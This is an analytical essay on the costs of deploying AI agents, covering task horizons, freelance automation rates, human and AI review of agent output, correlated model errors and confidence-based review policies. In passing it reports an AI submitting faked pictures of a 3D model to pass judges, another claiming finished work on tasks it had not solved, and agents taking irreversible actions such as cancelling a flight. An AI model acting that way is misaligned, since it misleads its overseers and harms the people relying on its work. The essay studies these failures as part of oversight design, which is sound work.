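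These horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test set had few long tasks. Its January version had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it barely changed the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a formula with a single T50 is unreliable for short tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

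Current prices are harder to compare. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 per task on a set of nine benchmarks, but gives no figure for how long a person would need. Keeping the forum model's $17.60 and changing only the horizon, to 40 hours, gives these results:

| Task length | Agent's cost ÷ person's, constant hazard | Agent's cost ÷ person's, falling hazard |
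|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 40 hours | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 80 hours | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 160 hours | 1.88 | 0.73 |

For the software tasks METR tests, agents now lose their price advantage at three to five working weeks, rather than the two or three working days estimated in early 2026. A one-week task, which cost 2.3 to 30 times as much with an agent as with a person in the forum model, now costs about a quarter as much. The agent would cost 0.4 to 0.6 times as much as the person if its true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, and 0.7 times as much if its charges had tripled. It would cost more than the person only if both were true.

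The model's timetable was also too slow. It assumed that horizons double every seven months, and so predicted a 40-hour horizon in late 2027 and a month-long one in January 2029. The 40-hour horizon arrived a year early, and at the current pace the month-long one would arrive in mid-2027. The claim that horizons matter more than prices has held up well, since all of the improvement in the table comes from T50.

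It also still applies only to work with quick, clear feedback. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. If the success rate is zero, no number of retries is enough. The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

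### Success on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, a much wider range of work than METR's tests cover. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the index's automation rate as the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the same model that can handle a week of software work.

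According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, agents were no less successful on projects that take humans longer. So neither Ord's rule nor Hamilton's would help a client guess which projects an agent will fail.

More retries may not help much either. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The remaining failures had often persisted through several rounds of correction, so they are probably more like the fire claims than like random errors.

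The index allows a rough estimate of cost per success on real jobs. Freelancers earned a little over $144,000 for its 240 projects, or about $600 each. The July tests capped Claude Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. At its 16.1% success rate, each acceptable project cost at most $932, well above what the freelancers earned. At a 41.3% success rate, the maximum would be $363 with the same budget, though Anthropic may have used a different one.

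A client who needs 100 such projects and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails would have paid up to $65,340 in July and up to $50,220 in November. Hiring only freelancers would cost $60,000. Using the agent could therefore have lost the client money in July, but would have saved at least 16% in November. The prices per project, $150 for the agent and $600 for a freelancer, suggest a saving of 75%.

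Both totals assume that the client recognises every bad result at no cost. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of people, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

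## What it costs to check an agent's work

When a wind farm stops, a meter shows it within seconds and costs almost nothing to read, but agents have no equivalent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on a model that submitted finished work in every trial, although an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. Its owner could not have detected the other 56% by counting submissions. Detecting such failures requires checking the work itself, which can take a skilled person hours when the work is skilled.

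### Review and redo

OpenAI's claim that models could do expert tasks roughly 100 times more cheaply left out human oversight. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that claim, calculated how much of the saving remains once a person reviews each draft. On the 220 tasks it used, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 in wages. GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes for about 76 cents, making it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper before counting review.

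They then supposed that an expert reviews the draft, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand:

expected time = agent's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

Here w is the chance that the draft is good enough. For GPT-5 it was 39%, the share of its drafts that other experts rated better than a professional's own work in a blind comparison. Review took 109 minutes on average. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast with the agent as without it.

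The expert could also keep requesting and reviewing new drafts until one passes. This takes an average of 1/w rounds, so the total is 113.5 ÷ 0.39 = 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. The same method can be used to calculate cost in money, with the expert's time priced at the median wage for each occupation.

| Model | Success rate (w) | Speedup: no review | Speedup: one try | Speedup: repeated tries | Times cheaper: no review | Times cheaper: one try | Times cheaper: repeated tries |
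|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A number below 1 means the agent made the job slower or more expensive. GPT-4o had by far the lowest price, at about 7 cents a draft, but was the only one of the four models that lost money. Without review, the break-even success rate for a single try is the agent's price divided by the person's, which is only 0.2% for GPT-5. Review adds the cost of the expert's checking time, which raises the threshold to ($0.76 + $86) ÷ $361, or 24%.

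The paper's calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which favours the agent. Such mistakes, a wrong diagnosis for example, made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. Other assumptions count against the agent. The calculation omits the cost of reviewing the professional's own work, although many firms do review it, and it ignores the chance that experts learn to give better instructions and review faster. The 109 minutes may also be too high, because graders took that long to rank at least two pieces of work against each other, and checking a single draft is a smaller job.

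The standard for success was also strict, since a draft had to beat a professional's work. When other experts reviewed the losing drafts, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the other ratings were for work a client could have used. A client who accepted every usable draft would keep roughly 82% of all drafts, and the speedup with one try would be about 2.2.

### The limit that review time sets

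Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review time limits the speedup from any agent. If someone spends 109 minutes reviewing every result, no task can take less time than that, so even an instant agent that never made a mistake would give a speedup of at most 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7. With GPT-5's actual drafting time, the limit is 3.56.

The limit is lower for work that is quick to do and slow to check. In the earlier example of an insurer with 80 easy claims, a person took 22.5 minutes to settle a claim and 12 minutes to check one. If examiners kept checking every claim at that pace, a perfect agent could make the work at most 1.9 times as fast. To exceed the limit, a firm has to review faster or leave some results unreviewed.

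Lijo also objects to the assumption that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from scratch. The speedup with one try is 3.56 if failed drafts take no time to repair, and 1.12 if every one needs a complete redo. The published data are not enough to tell where the true figure lies between the two. The objection seems right for much office work, where an expert may reject an otherwise fine draft over one wrong number, such as an amount misread from a bill. But a bad draft can also cost more than a redo, as it did with the insurer's hard claims.

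Lijo applied similar accounting to several published experiments, counting the extra errors as well as the time saved. In one, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, taking 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per 100 tasks, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

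In another experiment, by contrast, physicians using GPT-4 took two minutes longer per case, but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher. A third experiment, run by METR in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, or by 24% when comparing total hours. The programmers also spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing what reviewers sent back, compared with 9.7 without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. All these tools are far behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how much time an agent saves in late 2026. They do show why a time saving is hard to interpret without an error count.

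### How often reviewers miss errors

The GDPval formula assumes that the expert recognises every bad draft. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web and kept a log of its steps, with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran the agent on three errands at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to an online cart failed in 1 of 9 attempts, and collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site failed in 5 of 10. The third errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three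 of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries of the agent's work. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But each type of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

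For the third study, the researchers built a display around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary log. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small difference for a study of this size, and people decided slightly faster. The published averages imply that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers, since participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

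An examiner with money at stake might do better than a volunteer with about five minutes per answer. But the volunteers knew their job was to judge the answers, and several said they would not check so thoroughly in everyday life.

Missed errors make an agent look better to a firm that tracks only hours. If GDPval's expert missed 46% of bad drafts, the rate in the third study, the expert would redo fewer of them. The speedup with one try would rise from 1.12 to 1.64, but 28% of the finished work would fall below the standard.

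How long a careful reviewer should look depends on the agent's error rate. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error so far shrinks by the same proportion every minute. The best checking time is then:

checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (c − r)

Here q is the share of drafts with an error, k is the average time needed to find an error, r is the time needed to repair it, and c is the time lost if it goes out uncorrected. With k at 5 minutes, r at 10 and c at 600, q₀ is 0.85%. If the agent gets 20% of drafts wrong, the reviewer should spend 16 minutes on each, and if it gets 2% wrong, about four. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because a reviewer who expects fewer errors spends less time looking. In this model, a better agent saves checking time, but the finished work gets no more accurate until the agent's error rate falls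 below 0.85%.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate. A reviewer who thinks it is 2% when it is 20% saves almost 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors.

### Checking as a share of the total cost

The forum cost model in the previous section began as Stakenborg's *Agent Economics* (2026), and its updated version also includes the cost of checking. It assumes that reviewing an attempt takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task. At $150 an hour, checking adds $30 per hour of human-equivalent work to the agent's charge of $17.60, so it makes up 63% of the total. Both costs recur with every attempt, so this share is the same for short and long tasks.

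The update puts checking's share of the cost at 45–70% over a range of plausible assumptions. Halving the review time brings the share down to 46%, but the top of the range looks too low, because the share rises to 79% if the agent's charge per step falls from 22 cents to 10. The forum post gives 52% for that lower charge, which does not follow from its own formula. In GDPval, where a GPT-5 draft cost 76 cents and a review $86, checking was 99% of the combined cost.

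Checking also lowers the maximum task length at which an agent is cheaper than a person. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, checking raises the cost of a one-week task from 0.23 to 0.63 times a person's, and the agent stops being cheaper at about two working weeks instead of three to five. Making the agent free would raise that limit only to between two and a half and three and a half weeks, so a firm using such an agent would gain more from free checking than from a free agent.

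Researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA predict the same shift across the whole economy, with people increasingly monitoring and verifying agents' work as machines take over the tasks themselves (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 447*).

### Tests and proofs

Checks are cheapest when an ordinary program can run them. The forum model's author expects agents to be worth using first where such checks exist, as in software with automatic tests, mathematics with formal proofs, and trading strategies that can be tested on past prices.

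A formal proof is the strongest of these. A small, well-understood program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, so nobody has to follow the argument or trust its author. A person still has to check that the proven statement is the one that matters, but that is usually much less work. Few office tasks can be checked this way. For example, an insurer can have a program redo the arithmetic on every claim, but no program can prove that the washing machine caused the damage in the photographs.

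Tests are weaker because they try only some of the situations that software may meet. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR cautions that this does not show a basic limit on the agents' ability because, unlike human developers, they could not revise their work after feedback.

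Firms can write stricter tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a strengthened set of tests for the same benchmark rejects 18.6% of the changes that passed the original tests. But a test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often wrote these tests to validate one particular change, so a test may fail a different solution that works just as well. Each such false alarm takes up a person's time or leads the firm to throw away good work.

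### AI reviewers

A second AI model can review work for which no test exists, at very low cost. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that had passed the ordinary tests, though 55 of the changes were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort and could run the code and write tests. The 270 reviews by the largest model, Opus, cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each. The 270 by the smallest, Haiku, cost $1.23, or about half a cent each.

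Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and Haiku at low effort accepted 78%. False alarms were much rarer, occurring in about 9% of reviews of correct changes across all settings. The reviewers may have done somewhat better than this, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the task may not have required what the stricter test checked.

At 9 cents a review, a firm could afford several, but extra reviews help only if they catch errors the first one missed. If each reviewer missed 45% of errors independently of the others, two would together miss 20%, three would miss 9%, and five would miss 2%, at a cost of only 45 cents. Most of the evidence so far, however, suggests that models miss many of the same errors.

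*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The overlap may therefore grow as models improve.

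Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in such a panel is:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, so a manager who sees nine approvals on a draft should count them as about two. Adding more similar judges would never raise that figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

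Having an expensive model check a cheap one helps less than you might expect from its price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two cheap classifiers that grade work against a list of criteria with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The language models repeated 96% of the errors about which one classifier, Jev, was most confident. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated 50%. Sending only the classifiers' uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

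Some of this agreement may not be error, because the human ratings in these studies are partly a matter of taste, and the models may share a sensible reading of the criteria that the raters did not follow. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, human experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, and an AI grader agreed with them on 66%.

The best evidence for mixing models comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

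The reviewer's ability seems to matter a lot. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the weaker writer, and fixed 26 failures but broke five working programs. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failures and broke 13 working programs. A firm that adds a weaker reviewer because it comes from another company, and lets it edit the work, can end up with more errors than it started with.

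AI reviewers, like people, can be too trusting. In an experiment by Lijo, a Claude model reviewed short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the model looked up every figure and no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In a separate comparison, having a cheap model write the briefs and a stronger one review them cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone, and neither method let an error through.

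An AI reviewer that misses 45% of errors is too weak to replace a careful person on work that matters, but it can still save that person time. If GPT-5 keeps producing drafts for a GDPval task until an AI reviewer with the error rates from the code study accepts one, and the expert reviews only that draft, the share of good drafts among those the expert sees rises from 39% to 56%. The speedup with one human review rises from 1.12 to about 1.4. This assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success and that the AI reviewer does as well on office work as on code. It also assumes that the expert still catches every bad draft, which may be too hopeful, since the bad drafts that reach the expert have already got past one reviewer.

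## Choosing which results a person reviews

An examiner who checks every claim spends much of the day on claims that the agent got right. If the insurer could tell which results were likely to be wrong, it could send only those to a person. The closest published method for planning this kind of selective review is Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), which researchers at the AI data company Scale AI described in *READY or Not* in September 2026. It takes a reliability target, such as 76% of cases right, and looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

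The policy they tested has only one setting. The agent finishes each case and states its confidence as a percentage. If that figure is below the review threshold, a person reviews the result, and otherwise the firm uses it unchecked. A higher threshold means more review and, if the agent's confidence is at all informative, fewer escaped errors. The reliability of agent and reviewers together is:

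R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

Here c is the share of results that the firm accepts without review, a is the share of those accepted results that are right, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. The average cost per case is:

C = k_m + k_h × e

Here k_m is the agent's cost per case, k_h is the cost of one review, and e is the review rate, which equals 1 − c. The firm pays k_m on every case because the agent does the work before anyone decides whether to review it. If k_m and k_h are constant, the cheapest policy is the one with the lowest review rate.

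### One policy worked by hand

The researchers tried the method on clinical audits. In a typical case, the agent searches a patient's hospital records to find out whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "cannot tell". The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases, using half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. No clinician reviewed the cases that fell below the threshold, so they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

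For a 76% target, the threshold chosen for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sent 111 of the 375 test cases to review, or 29.6%. The published rates imply that 221 of the 264 accepted results were right, which is 83.7%. So:

R = 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856

Suppose either agent costs $2 per audit and a clinician's review costs $50 (both figures are invented). At Sonnet 5's review rate of 29.6%, the average cost per audit is $2 + $50 × 0.296 = $16.80. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 needed a review rate of 39.2% for the same target, which gives $21.60. Because of this $4.80 difference, a hospital could pay up to $6.80 per audit for Sonnet 5, more than three times GPT-5.4's assumed price, without spending more overall.

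Without any review, Sonnet 5 got 282 of the 375 test cases right and 93 wrong. The 111 cases sent to review included 50 of those errors, whereas 111 cases picked at random would have included about 28. The agent's confidence was therefore a useful but rough guide to which results needed review. The other 43 errors were not sent to review, and 61 of the results that were sent were already right.

### What the 16 systems needed

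A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next. The researchers therefore chose thresholds that exceeded the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. On the second half, they calculated a lower bound for reliability, a cautious estimate that allows for chance variation in the cases. A system qualified only if this lower bound reached the target. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

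| System | Right without review (first half) | Review rate for a 76% target | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |

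The researchers' main example is the pair in the middle, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. They were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The tie in accuracy was partly luck, since on the second half of the cases Sonnet 5 got 75.2% right and GPT-5.4 only 69.3%. That does not explain the gap in review rates, because the researchers set both thresholds on the first half, where the two were level. But review rates at a single target are also noisy, because an agent that states only a few different confidence levels gives the firm only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed 61.9% review against MiniMax's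 33.9% because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 is somewhat more secure, since it was larger at an 80% target, where Sonnet 5 needed 41.6% review and GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%, though the two were almost level at 71%.

GLM-5.2 failed although its estimated reliability, 76.2%, was just above the target. It had been 75.7% accurate on the first half, so a low threshold looked sufficient, but its accuracy fell to 71.5% on the second half. Reviewers saw only 41 of the 375 cases, so even perfect reviewers would have raised the lower bound only from 72.5% to about 73.6%. GLM-5.2 would have qualified with a margin of at least 7.5 points, at a review rate of 32%.

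At an 85% target, every system needed more than 90% of its results reviewed. This reflects the study's assumptions more than the agents' limits. Adding the five-point margin to the target gives 90%, the same accuracy the study assumed for reviewers, so a policy could hardly pass without reviewing nearly everything. The threshold chosen for Sonnet 5 at the 80% target had a review rate of 41.6% and a lower bound of 85.6%, so it would have met the 85% target too. A firm can't choose its threshold from the test results, but it could reasonably use more cases and a smaller margin.

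The results also depend on what counts as success. About 22% of runs broke a rule of sound auditing, for example by treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time it took place. Counting those runs as failures raised the average review rate across all targets from 53% to 70%. It also narrowed the gap between the two models at the 76% target, with Sonnet 5 at 41.6% and GPT-5.4 at 46.9%.

### Reviewers who are right 90% of the time

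The 90% figure for reviewers is probably too high for the cases they would receive. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made the answer key for these audits by taking the majority verdict of three AI systems on each case, and clinicians settled the 11 cases where all three differed. Clinicians then judged a sample of the cases, with the AI systems' reports in front of them, and agreed with the key on 91%. They agreed every time when the AI systems had been unanimous, but only 75% of the time when the systems had split two to one. When two clinicians judged the same case, they agreed 80% of the time.

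A review threshold sends people the doubtful cases, so their accuracy may be closer to 75–80% than to 90%. Some of the disagreement with the answer key may come from errors in the key, though, and nobody has measured how well clinicians do on the cases these thresholds select. In the tests of human reviewers described earlier, people accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers, which gives no reason to assume higher accuracy.

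The assumption about reviewer accuracy matters more for some systems than for others. With the thresholds in the table, Sonnet 5 still qualifies if reviewers are right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 qualifies only if they are right at least 80.5% of the time. When the researchers assumed 80% accuracy and chose new thresholds, the average review rate over all systems and targets rose from 53% to 76%, and under most policies a person reviewed every case. With perfect reviewers, the average rate was 39%.

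The constant cost per review is a simplification too. Doubtful cases probably take longer than average, and if each one took a clinician twice as long as in the example above, Sonnet 5's cost would rise from $16.80 to $31.60 per audit. The formula also omits the cost of reviewers waiting for work and of cases waiting for a reviewer. READY permits costs that vary from case to case, but the clinical study did not measure any.

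A firm that adopts a threshold would also need to pay for checks on a random sample of the results it accepts without review. Otherwise, nobody would notice if those results got worse, for instance after a hospital changed how it keeps its records.

### How much an agent's confidence reveals

A threshold works only if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The 16 systems scored between 56% and 71%, with Sonnet 5 at 68% and GPT-5.4 at 60%. These scores had almost no connection with the systems' accuracy, so a firm can't infer them from a benchmark ranking.

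Confidence can be even less informative, as *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and the same models then reviewed the finished code and estimated its chance of being right. The average estimates ranged from 61% to 77%, while the true success rates were 22% to 35%. The estimates barely separated good code from bad, scoring 51–58% on the measure above. The models did slightly better, at 53–64%, when they could read the existing software but had not yet seen a proposed solution, perhaps because a plausible solution raises their confidence. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence and seemed to improve the ranking for two of the three models, but it raised the cost of a review from 23 cents to 52. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance,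 and newer models may do better.

A review threshold can still work when an agent is overconfident. If the agent always overstates its confidence by 20 points, its answers are still ranked correctly, and the firm can set the threshold 20 points higher. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence was useful for ranking, but not as a probability before recalibration. It is worse if an agent's confidence is calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that states 72% on every case, and is right on 72% of them, is perfectly calibrated but gives the firm no help in choosing what to review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tested 15 models, found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones has improved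 on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of research tasks.

Other signals may work better than confidence alone. In the clinical study, "cannot tell" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain yes or no. Sending every "cannot tell" to a person, along with the least confident of the other answers, meant reviewing 49% of results on average, slightly below the 53% for confidence alone. The researchers had included this policy as an example of what not to do, but reported that it held up. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole record of an agent's run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) estimates it from the model's internal activity. This method beat the usual confidence measures on three small open models, but a firm that rents a model from its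 maker usually can't see that activity.

A firm can also plan its reviews before it has an agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses the log of a firm's past cases to estimate how much human oversight each level of reliability would require. An agent is most likely to need a person at steps with few precedents or many possible next steps.

### Keeping the costliest checks for the most dangerous actions

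READY's formula for reliability treats all failures as equal, so overpaying a claim by $5 counts the same as overpaying it by $50,000. A simple rule that takes the stakes into account, though it is not part of READY, is to review a result when:

chance it is wrong × chance the reviewer corrects it × loss if it goes uncorrected > cost of the review

If 2% of an agent's claims are wrong, reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, and a review costs $10, then reviewing a claim pays when an error would cost more than $625. This rule needs an accurate probability of error, not just a ranking of claims by how likely they are to be wrong. Overconfidence that can be harmless when using a threshold would cause this rule to skip reviews that are worth paying for.

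READY lets a firm add a limit on severe losses, such as a cap on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. The clinical study did not use such a limit. In a test set of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, too few to support much of a conclusion.

To prevent the worst harms, some people propose very expensive oversight for a small share of actions. A firm might require several independent checks, a specially vetted model or a senior manager's approval. If this makes an action 100 times as expensive and 0.1% of actions need it, the total cost rises by about 10%. If 1% need it, the total roughly doubles. The proposal is therefore affordable only if dangerous actions are rare and the firm can recognise them beforehand.

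Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If each of those cost 100 times as much as any other call, the total cost would rise by 79%, but the category includes ordinary emails to customers, so the dangerous share is probably much smaller. The 0.8% figure is rough because a Claude model labeled each call without seeing the longer sequence it belonged to. Even rare actions can affect many tasks. If a task takes 50 tool calls and irreversible ones occur at random, about a third of tasks will contain at least one.

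Recognizing the dangerous actions is the harder condition to meet. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automatic filter flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The filter then flags about 21 actions in every 1,000, nearly all of them harmless, and the firm's total cost triples instead of rising by 10%. The filter also misses one dangerous action in ten, which gets only the ordinary treatment however much the firm spends on the flagged ones.

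Agents are not yet good at recognising when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other had a small change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that meant the agent should refuse or ask. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a traveller's flight and then discovering that the replacement was unavailable. A review threshold like the one in the clinical study would not prevent such errors, because it applies only after the agent has finished.

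*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm can accept, detecting it afterwards is never enough. The firm needs a barrier that does not depend on the agent's judgment, such as a permission the agent cannot hold or a separate path with its own authorisation. For example, an insurer could let its agent prepare any payment but not release one above $10,000, so that recognising a dangerous action requires only reading the amount.

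Such barriers work when a single action is visibly dangerous, but not when the harm is spread over many small ones. If the agent misreads one clause of a policy and overpays 5,000 claims by $300 each, the insurer loses $1.5 million even though no payment comes near the limit.

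## How many workers a group of agents can replace

A review threshold helps only while the agent is running. When it stops, people have to settle the claims, and an insurer that has let most of its examiners go will leave customers waiting. The insurer therefore needs to know how many examiners it can safely do without. Grid planners face the same question when they want to close a dependable plant because the grid has gained wind farms, and they answer it by calculating the wind farms' capacity credit.

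### How often supply may fall short

No grid is perfectly reliable, so planners first choose how many shortages to tolerate. They usually measure this by loss-of-load expectation (LOLE). *Metrics Explainers*, from the power industry research institute EPRI, defines LOLE as the expected number of periods in which supply cannot meet demand. To estimate it, a planner simulates the grid many times with different weather and breakdowns. If 1,000 simulated years contain 100 days with a shortage, the LOLE is 0.1 days a year. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) uses the same limit, one occurrence in ten years.

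A shortage in this sense doesn't have to cause a blackout. EPRI explains that a neighbouring grid can often send emergency power, or operators can lower the voltage. An insurer has similar options, such as overtime.

How strict a reliability target is depends on whether it counts days or hours. In PJM's two latest studies, an LOLE of 0.1 days a year meant only 0.35 to 0.38 hours of shortage a year, because a shortage of a few hours counts as a whole day (Rocha-Garrido, 2026, *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR), and Effective Load Carrying*). Someone who read "one day in ten years" as 24 hours in ten years would allow 2.4 hours a year, six or seven times as much. An insurer that promises to have its work covered "99% of the time" should likewise say whether it means hours or days.

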